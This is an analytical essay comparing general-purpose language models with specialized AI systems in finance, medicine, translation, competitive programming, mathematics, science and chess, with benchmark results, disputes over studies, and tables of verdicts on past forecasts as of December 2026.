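Barnett's 2023 criticism of Drexler included an economic explanation of why separate systems had lost ground. Suppose a foundation model costs *F* to train and *a* to adapt to each task, while a separate system costs *C* per task to train from scratch. For *n* tasks the general route costs *F* + *an* and the separate route costs *Cn*. The general route is cheaper when

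*n* > *F* / (*C* − *a*)

With *F* = $100 million, *C* = $1 million and *a* = $10,000, the two routes cost the same at about 101 tasks.

| Number of tasks | General route | Separate systems |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100.1 million | $10 million |
| 101 | $101.01 million | $101 million |
| 1,000 | $110 million | $1,000 million |

The tasks can belong to different companies. A laboratory can recover *F* from thousands of customers, so a hospital compares the price of adapting somebody else's model with the cost of training its own.

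The result depends mostly on *C*, the cost of automating a single task from scratch. Barnett's illustration used far larger numbers: $1 trillion for *C*, $999 billion for a general model, and $1 billion for each adaptation. With those numbers, the general model breaks even at 999 / (1,000 − 1) = 1 task. Barnett was in effect assuming that a system which does even one valuable task well needs nearly all the training that a general system needs. That is plausible for translating a novel, which can require knowledge of anything the novel mentions, but false for a spam filter. If tasks are so simple that *C* is lower than *a*, the cost of each adaptation, the general model is never the less expensive option, however many tasks it is adapted to.

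Barnett concluded that only a few companies would be able to afford *F*, so most AI systems would descend from a handful of models and might inherit the same faults. Barnett also concluded that specialized models would survive, because a large general model is expensive to run. A company would adapt a model to one task, then shrink it as far as the task allowed. Barnett thought a model doing a chief executive's job might need all its breadth, while one doing translation could probably manage with much less.

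### BloombergGPT

A specialized model might still keep its lead if it was trained on data that developers of general-purpose models didn't have. Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, was well placed to test this. Shijie Wu and colleagues there assembled 363 billion tokens of financial text, including news, company filings and press releases, much of it from Bloomberg's own archives. They added 345 billion tokens of general text so that the model would also handle ordinary language, and trained a 50-billion-parameter model from scratch on most of this mixture. Training took about 1.3 million GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $2.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

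BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 on five public tests of financial language. BLOOM, the best of the general models in the comparison, averaged 54.4 although it was more than three times as large. BLOOM was a rather weak baseline because its training was spread over 46 human languages. Still, the result suggests that training on financial text helped a lot for a given model size.

Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT on March 30, 2023, 16 days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Xianzhi Li and colleagues, at Queen's University in Canada and JPMorgan, soon compared the two models on the same public tests. One test consisted of chains of questions about the figures in company reports, where each answer could depend on the one before. GPT-4 got 76.5% right without any examples, compared with 43.4% for BloombergGPT and 68.9% for a model built specifically for such questions. GPT-4 was also far better at judging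 the sentiment of financial news. BloombergGPT was slightly better than GPT-4 at finding the names of people and companies in financial documents, and a fine-tuned BERT beat both at classifying headlines about the price of gold.

BloombergGPT had already lost its lead to the best general model, GPT-4, before Bloomberg announced it. This doesn't show that the financial data was useless, because GPT-4 was trained with far more computation. OpenAI has never published the training budget, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at around 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, about 90 times what Bloomberg used. Nobody has trained a BloombergGPT of GPT-4's size. This gap in the evidence didn't matter to a bank choosing a model in 2023, because GPT-4 was the one it could buy. By 2025 Anthropic was selling financial firms a version of Claude as a general model connected to their data.

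### Medprompt and the clinical notes

In 2020 Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft argued that in fields with plenty of text, such as biomedicine, it is better to train a language model from scratch on that text alone than to start from a general model. Their biomedical version of BERT did better than versions that others had adapted from the general one. Vocabulary was part of the reason, since the general BERT had to break the drug name "naloxone" into four meaningless pieces.

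Three years later, two of the people behind that paper also worked on a Microsoft study that came out the other way. Harsha Nori and colleagues tested GPT-4 on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The record belonged to Med-PaLM 2, a general Google model that Google had fine-tuned for medicine, with 86.5%. GPT-4 on its own got about 82%. The researchers didn't train it further, but used a procedure they called Medprompt:

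1. GPT-4 answers thousands of practice questions and writes out its reasoning. The software stores the cases where it reached the right answer.
2. For each new question, the software finds the five most similar stored questions, by comparing vectors, and puts them in the prompt together with the reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answers five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, because models tend to favor certain positions. The most common answer wins.

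With this, GPT-4 scored 90.2%, making about 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2 (9.8% against 13.5%). In the terms used for Vanderbilt's assistant, this was a medical product built around a general model. The study doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the two systems had different base models. A fine-tuned GPT-4 might have done better still. The procedure was soon out of date. In 2024 the same group reported that OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 96% with a plain prompt, and that adding examples tended to lower its accuracy.

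*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* had reached the opposite conclusion in February 2023. Eric Lehman and colleagues compared twelve models, ranging from 220 million to 175 billion parameters, on three tasks using real hospital records, such as finding the answer to a doctor's question in a radiology report. Small models trained on clinical notes and then fine-tuned clearly beat GPT-3 with examples in the prompt, even when few labeled records were available for fine-tuning. They also matched or beat much larger fine-tuned models trained on general text.

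GPT-4 came out a month later, so the study did not test it. The specialized models also had an advantage because their training notes and the test records came from the same Boston hospital. A hospital that builds its own model would have the same advantage, so I would not dismiss it as a flaw.

The two studies tested models on different kinds of text. Exam questions cover textbook medicine in clear prose, and the web has plenty of similar writing. Hospital notes are full of abbreviations, typing errors and half-sentences, and privacy law keeps nearly all of them off the web, so a general model had probably seen very few. Specialized models therefore had better prospects where the data was private, though the dispute over medical tools was still going on in 2026, when the physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues preferred a specialized tool.

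### Machine translation up to 2026

Translation has the longest record of any of these tasks, because the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has held a contest nearly every year since 2006. Translation research also produced the transformer, the general design that replaced specialized translation systems. Google researchers invented it in 2017 and showed that it worked on WMT's English–German and English–French data.

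GPT-3 could already compete with specialized systems at translating into English. With examples in the prompt, it scored 39.2 on BLEU from French to English, above the 35.0 of the best specialized system that OpenAI had found. From English to Romanian, it scored 21.0, while the best specialized system scored 38.5. About 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English, so it wrote English far better than Romanian.

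In 2023, the organizers of the WMT machine translation contest wrote that large language models were "here but not quite there yet". *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that a year later the general model Claude 3.5 Sonnet won nine language pairs. Tower, a language model that the translation company Unbabel had tuned for translation, won eight, with ties counting as wins for both. The 2025 contest had 60 systems, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 2.5 had the most wins in the human evaluation, and *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports that dedicated engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below language models on every task.

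By September 2026, machine translation had "almost fully transitioned" to language models, according to *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026). The WMT translation contest had also begun attaching instructions to its texts, such as to use a formal tone, follow a glossary or keep a web page's code intact. Older engines could not take such instructions, so part of the language models' lead came from the broader task.

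The specialized translation systems that remained in 2026 were nearly all general models with further training in translation. Three of them allow a comparison on WMT's 2026 texts. Cohere built North Small Translate on the same foundation as its general model Command A+. In *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted a general model from Alibaba with only 14 billion parameters. Tencent's model, described in *Hy-MT3* (2026), uses about 3 billion parameters at a time. In each case, another language model scored the translations.

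| Translation model | Its score | General models' scores | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Small Translate | 83.6 | Command A+: 76.5 | 0–100 |
| Qwen-MT-Lumen | 4.60 | GPT-5.5: 4.63; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 4.59 | 1–5 |
| Hy-MT3 | 85.6 | Qwen3.8-Max: 86.9; GPT-6.1 Sol, reasoning first: 89.5 | 0–100 |

Cohere's comparison is the most useful for judging specialization because both models had the same foundation. Training for translation added seven points. But on an older set of texts, scored with a different automatic measure, the general-purpose Command A+ was slightly ahead, at 81.0 against 80.6.

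Automatic scores can also miss translations in the wrong language and overrate smaller models. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that used automatic scores to pick the best of seven models' translations for each of 3,277 documents. Before the researchers added a language check, about 150 of the selected translations were in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian in place of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Two models made for translation supplied 42% of the final selections. Human judges rated the selections level with the strongest systems where they came from a frontier model, and up to 17 points lower out of 100 where they didn't.

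Another reason to have humans evaluate Qwen-MT-Lumen was that the model that scored it had also supplied the reward during its training. LLM Reference's *Best LLM for translation* (2026) gives Qwen-MT-Lumen's average rank in WMT's human evaluation as 6.8, between Gemini 3.1 Pro at 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at 8.6. The small specialist had kept up with two frontier models from the first half of the year, although both Google and OpenAI had released newer ones by November.

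Barnett's point about running costs fits this record well. In November 2026, LLM Reference listed the predecessor of Hy-MT3 at $0.29 per million output tokens and GPT-5.5 at $30. At those prices, a company that spends $10,000 adapting a small model recovers the money after about 340 million output tokens, if the quality is good enough for its purpose. Researchers are also studying the shrinking that Barnett expected. Gowda (2026) describes a separate WMT contest with two tracks. In the first, participants all compress the same general model for translation. In the second, they may start from any model with fewer than 20 billion parameters, which tests whether choosing or specializing a model works better than compressing the shared one.

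Translation engines trained from scratch on sentence pairs lost their lead between 2023 and 2025. Specialized translation models still exist, but they are now built from general models, and their main appeal is their lower price.

### Verdicts

| Author and date | Claim and level | Horizon | Measure | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, 2020 | Fields with plenty of text should train models from scratch on that text alone (model) | None | Scores on the field's own tasks | Held for a time |
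| Gwern, 2022 | Big companies will keep general language models behind the scenes (product) | 2024 | Public access to such models | Failed |
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | A model trained largely on financial text will beat general models at financial tasks (model) | None | Public tests of financial language | Held against the general models it was compared with; failed against GPT-4 on most tests |
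| Lehman and colleagues, 2023 | Hospitals still need small clinical models for their records (model) | None | Accuracy on real hospital notes | Held against GPT-3; still open against newer models |
| Barnett, 2023 | Most AI systems will descend from a few foundation models (model) | None | How companies build their systems | Held so far for language |
| Barnett, 2023 | Companies will shrink adapted models to save running costs (model) | None | Size of the models in use for narrow tasks | Still open; small models are already on sale for translation |

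## General and specialist models compared, 2024 to 2026

Cohere's two translation models were built on the same foundation, so the gap between their scores measured how much training for translation had added. In most other comparisons between general and specialized models, the general model is also larger or newer, and may win for that reason alone. This matters for forecasts because a lead that comes from newer training could shrink if general models' progress slows.

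### o1-ioi and o3

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for secondary school students. It has six hard problems, each divided into subtasks worth part of the points. In September 2024 OpenAI entered a specialized system called o1-ioi. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi with o1, the general model it came from, and o3, a later general model.

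OpenAI first gave o1 further reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems. Contestants may submit at most 50 programs per problem, so engineers also designed a procedure for choosing them:

1. The model writes 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It also writes code that produces random test inputs and code that checks whether an input obeys the rules of the subtask. The software keeps 256 inputs that pass at least 75% of the checks.
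3. The software runs every program on these inputs and groups together the programs whose outputs all match.
4. It ranks the groups, with penalties for failed tests, and submits the best program from the best group. It takes turns among the subtasks, starting with the hardest.

Grouping helps because correct programs all give the same outputs, while wrong ones tend to be wrong in different ways.

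Under the contest's rules, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty programs picked at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure added 57 points. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The model had evidently written many good programs that the procedure did not select.

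OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six problems, and it scored 396 with the normal limit of 50 submissions. OpenAI sampled only 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation, without dividing the problems into subtasks or grouping the programs. During training, o3 had learned to test its own work, often by writing a second program that was slow but simple and comparing the outputs of the two.

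OpenAI also simulated contests from Codeforces, a website where programmers earn ratings much like those in chess.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, which does not reason at length | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with the extra training only | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that failed the public tests | 2,092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, with the full procedure | 2,214 | 98th |
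| o3 | 2,724 | 99.8th |

Specialization raised o1's rating by 541 points, with three quarters of the gain coming from the hand-designed selection. o3 then scored 510 points higher than the specialized o1. On this scale, a contestant rated 510 points above another should finish ahead about 95% of the time.

The rise from o1 to o1-ioi is good evidence that specialization helps a given model. Although o3 scored higher still, this doesn't show that generality helps, because o3 had also received more reinforcement learning and, for the IOI test, fresher training data. OpenAI checked that the contest problems were not in that data. The specialist's lead was short, as OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, less than four months after the contest.

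At the 2025 IOI, OpenAI used several general reasoning models, none trained for the contest, and a simpler selection procedure. The system would have placed sixth among 330 human contestants.

Other developers continued to use elaborate procedures. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Nvidia that also generates many programs, groups them by behavior, ranks the groups and submits from them in turn. The method brought gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, to the gold medal level on the 2025 problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) adds specialized training to this kind of approach, using a large collection of contest problems and rewards for programs that run correctly. Its developers made their design choices by testing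 on the 2025 contest, so the 2026 contest is a fairer test of their models. These procedures seem most useful to people who can't get a stronger general model or can't wait for one.

### From AlphaProof to general models in mathematics

Mathematics systems were much more specialized at first. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

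AlphaProof worked in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A proof in Lean is a series of commands, each of which replaces the current goal with simpler ones. To prove that a statement holds for every whole number *n*, for example, one command splits the goal into the case of 0 and the step from *n* to *n* + 1. AlphaProof's neural network suggested commands, and a search like AlphaZero's explored the promising ones. Lean rejected invalid commands and confirmed when no goals were left, much as the rules of chess determined legal moves and wins for AlphaZero. Because Lean did this automatically, the system could practice on tens of millions of problems without a person checking its proofs.

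As with AlphaZero, a fairly general method produced a specialized model. AlphaProof worked only in Lean, so people translated the contest problems by hand. AlphaProof took up to three days to solve some of them, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry, in its own formal language, and solved that year's geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translation. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

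A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. Neither used Lean during the contest. The IMO's own graders marked Google's proofs, and OpenAI hired three former medalists to mark its proofs.

OpenAI's researchers said that their model was a general reasoning model, which they had not built for the olympiad. They used it unchanged in their IOI entry a few weeks later. Google called its model an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. It had trained this version on additional theorem-proving data, given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and put general hints about olympiad problems in its instructions. OpenAI's result is therefore better evidence for a general model, although outsiders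 can't check what data OpenAI trained the model on. The version of Deep Think that Google released to subscribers that August was faster but reached only bronze level on the same problems in Google's own tests.

In 2025, general models matched specialized ones but did not surpass them. Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, and Aristotle, from the American startup Harmonic, are specialized systems that each produced Lean proofs for five of the six problems, though Seed-Prover needed extra time after the contest. In November, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a general model with further training in mathematics, which also solved five and wrote its proofs in prose.

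By late 2026, AI was solving major open problems. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs came with versions for Lean, a proof assistant. Quanta Magazine reported in its November article *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* that Anthropic lists Claude, its general model, as the author of such papers, while OpenAI lists the company.

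AlphaProof needed Lean at every step, whereas the Lean versions of the 2026 proofs let other people confirm a result without checking every line themselves. The laboratories may also have used Lean to reward correct proofs during training. If so, a specialized tool helped to produce the general models' ability, much as specialized chips did.

### The Nature Medicine study

The main comparison in medicine led to a public dispute, partly because somebody has to judge whether medical advice is good, whereas programs can test code and Lean can check proofs.

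The study tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products that many American doctors use. Both look up clinical guidelines, research papers or expert summaries and use a language model to write an answer from them. One of the study's peer reviewers pointed out that both have a language model at their core. Medprompt was also built this way, but the makers of these two products don't publish which models they use or how they trained them. A tool could therefore lose because of an outdated model, a poor search or an awkward layout, and the study's results don't show which.

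Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, first compared the tools with three general models from 2025. The final version, which Nature Medicine published in June 2026, used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 and had three parts:

- 500 multiple-choice exam questions from MedQA.
- 500 items from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations made by OpenAI. Each has a checklist that physicians wrote, and the three general models graded the answers against it by majority vote.
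- 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, had put to its internal version of GPT. Twelve physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them.

Six systems, including the AI summaries in Google's search engine, answered the clinicians' questions. Three physicians rated each answer, for a total of 1,800 ratings. *Medicine*, Dennstädt's article for the German technology site heise, lists the scores.

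| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (0–100) | Clinicians' questions (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google's AI summaries | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models scored higher on all three tests. On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500. The gap was much larger on HealthBench, but HealthBench is the weakest of the three tests because general models did the grading.

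The clinicians' questions are the best evidence because they had never been public, so no model could have trained on them. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, all 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. They agreed much less about individual answers. The reliability of their ratings was 0.10 to 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although their scores rarely differed by more than a point. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful advice or made things up. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% for most of the others. OpenEvidence got its lowest marks for clarity, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge.

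### What the reviewers and the companies objected to

The first version had no physician ratings. A reviewer objected that OpenAI had made HealthBench, an OpenAI model was the only grader, and another OpenAI model had come first. The reviewer added that the general models might have seen both public tests during training, and that the researchers had queried them through an API but had typed questions for the clinical tools into a web page. In response, the researchers added the clinicians' questions and replaced the single grader with the panel of three. The reviewer still found some circularity, and the researchers agreed that readers should treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

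They also declined a suggestion to give all the answers the same length or format, arguing that a doctor who uses a tool has to read its answers in the layout it gives them. Letting length and format vary is reasonable in a test of products but would be a flaw in a test of medical knowledge.

Another problem is that some of the clinical tools' answers were up to five months older than the general models' answers. According to the review file, the researchers queried the general models in February 2026, but ran some OpenEvidence queries in September 2025 and some UpToDate queries in November 2025.

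OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. According to Spichak, the company claimed that the researchers had asked to use its system to power an in-house medical AI, and that the study "coincidentally appeared" after OpenEvidence refused. The company called this an undisclosed conflict of interest. UpToDate said the sample was small and could not be reproduced because the researchers had released only some of the clinicians' questions. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the hospital and the journal required.

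The researchers have a stake in the answer. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that they suggest hospitals develop their own language models, and NYU is working on one. That interest could have influenced which 100 questions went into the test, but it can't easily explain the physicians' ratings, since the physicians did not know which system's answers they were reading.

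OpenEvidence also argued that HealthBench rewards style, and cited an answer that lost 20% for lacking a particular email header. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski accepts that the review history confirms some of the company's concerns. But he notes that OpenEvidence had advertised a perfect score on the American licensing exam a year earlier, and wonders whether it would have dismissed the exam if its tool had done badly.

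### The contrary preprint

*Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison three days after the study came out. Less than two weeks later, they published the preprint in which physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

Feng and colleagues used 620 questions from OpenEvidence's own users. They showed 149 physicians pairs of answers, without naming the systems, on topics from each physician's specialty. Each system's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude and Gemini about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence's highest score, +39, was for the quality of its sources.

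OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, carried it out and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the survey. But none of the researchers worked for the company, and the statistician analyzed the results without knowing which system was which. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also favored it on accuracy, by 23 points compared with 34 among account holders. GPT-5.5's poor result is partly due to length, because its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead, because it still led by 17 points when its answer was the shorter one.

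Each side won on questions from its own users. NYU's clinicians typed short questions into a version of GPT, and Palmer reports that the questions to OpenEvidence were far longer. People probably learn what a tool is good at and ask it those kinds of questions, so a sample of its users' questions favors that tool even if nobody intends that.

The two studies' HealthBench results also conflict, and this explanation doesn't apply to them. When AI graders scored answers against the checklists, OpenEvidence finished at least 14 points behind every general model. When physicians compared pairs of answers to 187 HealthBench questions, it led by 14 points on accuracy and by more on every other measure. The studies used different versions of the systems and different questions, but the reversal suggests that the scoring method had a large effect on the outcome.

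### Severe errors in medical advice

A third group measured harm. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tests whether AI recommendations could injure patients, using cases from real requests for a specialist's advice. For each case, the researchers rated the possible harm of many plausible recommendations, including harm from leaving something out.

Palmer reports that in a July 2026 update, four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, while general models made them in 8.9% to 24.6%. Most of the errors were omissions.

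This is the strongest evidence for the clinical tools, because the research group was independent and the cases did not come from any tool's users. However, the companies chose whether to take part. Those that did agreed after the researchers had published sample cases and the grading rules, and UpToDate did not take part. One of the Nature Medicine reviewers said that a specialized model had led the best general one only very narrowly in an earlier version of the test.

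The results in medicine contradict each other less than the companies' statements do. A general model can write a clearer answer to a short question and still be more likely to leave out a necessary test. None of the studies measured patient outcomes.

### Science models and a biology model

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions from chemistry, biology and materials science. For each question, a model had to work out which conclusion was supported by laboratory evidence such as spectra, microscope images or X-ray patterns. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four science-specialized models averaged 25.0%. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 54.9%, and the best specialized model scored 29.0%.

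The gap is large, but all four specialized models belong to one family, Intern, because few other science models can process images. The averages therefore compare one family with models from eleven companies, including the largest in the field. Han and colleagues write that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialization from those of size and training. Most of these researchers work for Alibaba, which makes some of the general models tested.

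One of the four specialized models is Intern-S1-Pro, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. However, the laboratory's paper, *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), presents the model as a success for generality and calls it a "Specializable Generalist". It has a trillion parameters and handles ordinary language, programming and images as well as more than 100 scientific tasks. Whether it counts as general or specialized depends on what it is compared with. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledged this problem with sharp definitions.

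The laboratory compared Intern-S1-Pro, a general model, with a model trained only for biology on 21 tasks, such as using a protein's sequence to predict how brightly the protein glows. Both models had learned from the same biological data. Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.5 across the tasks, compared with 39.2 for the biology model, and scored higher on 17 of them.

Two tasks account for almost half of Intern-S1-Pro's total gain over the biology model. On protein brightness, Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.1 and the biology model 2.6. On classifying enzymes, the scores were 72.7 and 19.8. Without those two tasks, Intern-S1-Pro would still have a clear lead, with an average of 50.0 against 42.2. The biology model scored higher on sorting RNA molecules into families, by 63.1 to 34.5.

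Shared data makes this a better test of transfer than most. But Intern-S1-Pro was also far larger, and its makers had rewritten the biological data in more fluent language. To isolate the effect of general training, they would have to train a second trillion-parameter model on the biology data alone, at great expense. They also report that carelessly mixing scientific and general data causes negative transfer. To limit this, they put different instructions before each kind of data during training so the model could keep them apart.

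The paper also contains evidence that specialized data helps. On the same biology tasks, Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 10.2. Those models had probably seen few DNA or protein sequences paired with laboratory measurements. On questions about microscope images, where general skill at reading pictures helps more, Gemini 3 Pro beat Intern-S1-Pro 69.0 to 63.3.

### Which comparisons isolate specialization

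The best way to isolate the effect of specialization is to compare a specialized model with the general model it was built from. Google made this comparison with MedGemma, a medical version of its small general model Gemma 3. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma scored only slightly lower on general tests than Gemma models of the same size. It beat much larger general models on medical images. The smallest MedGemma also cost 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison.

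*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* compares medical and general models. MedGemma, a medical model, often came second, but the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The paper warns against concluding that medical fine-tuning doesn't work, since the models also differed in age, scale and overall ability. The same warning applies to most comparisons since 2024.

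| Comparison | What differed besides specialization | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| o1 and o1-ioi | Almost nothing | Specialized |
| MedGemma and Gemma 3 of the same size | Almost nothing | Specialized on medicine; general, slightly, elsewhere |
| o1-ioi and o3 | Age and amount of training | General |
| AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2, and the 2025 olympiad models | A year of progress; different problems | General |
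| Clinical tools and general models | Underlying model, age, search, layout | Depends on the questions and the scoring |
| Intern models and 24 general models | Developer, size, age | General |
| A biology model and Intern-S1-Pro | Size and wording of the data | General, on 17 of 21 tasks |

Specialization helped in both comparisons that held the underlying model fixed. Wherever the general model clearly won, it was also newer, larger or much more extensively trained. So general models have been winning mainly because their makers spend more and release new versions faster. There is little evidence that breadth itself makes a model better at a given task.

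A developer of specialized models can respond by starting from the newest general model each time, if its owner allows this. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how long the lead lasts, and o1-ioi's lasted less than four months. One of the Nature Medicine reviewers suggested that progress in general models might slow, and that the advantage of medical tuning could then become visible. The researchers agreed that their ranking reflected a single point in time.

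### Verdicts

| Author and date | Claim and level | Horizon | Measure | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Reinforcement learning can replace hand-designed contest strategies (method) | None | Contest scores with equal limits on submissions | Held for OpenAI's own models; designed strategies still help weaker ones |
| Makers of clinical AI tools, by 2025 | Tools specialized for medicine serve doctors better than general models (product) | None | Physicians' blind ratings; severe errors | Still open; ahead on severe errors |
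| Nature Medicine reviewer, by 2026 | Medical tuning may show its advantage once general models improve more slowly (model) | None | Medical tests after a slowdown | Still open; no slowdown yet |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026 | A large enough general model, trained jointly, can beat specialized models at narrow tasks (model) | None | 21 biology tasks | Held on 17 of them, against a much smaller model |

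## Where specialized systems still lead in 2026

General models beat specialized systems in most recent tests that gave both the same questions. But in a few fields, specialized systems lead by so much that researchers rarely run such tests. Some companies have also trained models for their own work and reported better or much cheaper results than they got from any frontier model. These fields and companies are the best evidence for the forecast that specialized systems will last.

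### Chess

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking eight moves ahead (four for each side) produces 35<sup>8</sup>, or more than two trillion, sequences. Programs reduce this number with alpha-beta pruning. Once a program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it can ignore the opponent's other replies to that move. If it examines the best moves first, it needs only about three million sequences.

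IBM's Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second in 1997 and scored them with a formula its engineers had written with help from grandmasters. Twenty years later AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 a second, but its neural network was much better at judging positions and choosing which moves to explore. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Critics objected that DeepMind had used a year-old version of Stockfish with unfavorable settings. In a longer match against a newer version, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six.

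Volunteers rebuilt AlphaZero's method as Leela Chess Zero, which won the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019 and 2020. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020 and later dropped their handwritten scoring formula. According to the Stockfish project, the current version, Stockfish 19, uses a network trained on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had scored. On the best hardware, the program can search more than 500 million positions a second. Chessdom reports that Stockfish won the 2026 championship, its 12th in a row, by 59 points to 41.

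Language models are far behind. The website ChessBenchLLM rates them on the scale of Lichess, a popular chess server. In November 2026 it gave Gemini 4 Carbon 2,243 points, GPT-6 Astra 1,996 and Claude Fable 5.2 1,867. Carbon had played only 13 games, so its true rating could easily be 200 points higher or lower. Stockfish had passed 3,700 on a rating list for chess programs by August 2025, according to Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE*. For a player rated *d* points below an opponent, the expected score per game is

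1 / (1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>)

If the two rating scales matched, Carbon would score about one point in 4,400 games against Stockfish. They don't match exactly, but even if correcting for the difference raised Carbon's rating by 500 points relative to Stockfish's, Carbon would score about one point in 250 games.

General models have improved quickly from a low level. Of the models tested in *LLM CHESS* (2025), only OpenAI's o3 played better than the average Chess.com user, who is rated 611. When Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) came out that December, no frontier model could solve 40% of its puzzles, while the two best of five human players solved 75% of a sample. On ChessBenchLLM's scale, Google's best model gained 280 points between November 2025 and November 2026. Stockfish's last two major versions gained about 45 points each. If one such version comes out each year and the scales are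 comparable, language models would draw level in about six years, according to the catch-up formula. This estimate is very rough, and AI companies have little reason to put much effort into chess. A GPT-3.5 model from 2023 is still rated slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, though the difference is within the margin of error.

A small language model with chess training can beat frontier models at chess. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a Leela network, which reads the board, to a general three-billion-parameter language model, which writes an explanation. The combined model, QUEEN, practiced by analyzing the positions after its three most promising moves, merging those analyses into one explanation and training on the result. Seven rounds of this training raised its rating from 1,782 to 2,697, close to the median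 grandmaster's 2,730. In the same test, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2,201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2,071. ChessBenchLLM gives GPT-5.6 Sol only 1,587, so these ratings depend a lot on the prompts, the opponents and the type of game. Removing the Leela network from an early version of QUEEN lowered its rating from 1,782 to 514. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, rated its own use of chess concepts above QUEEN's.

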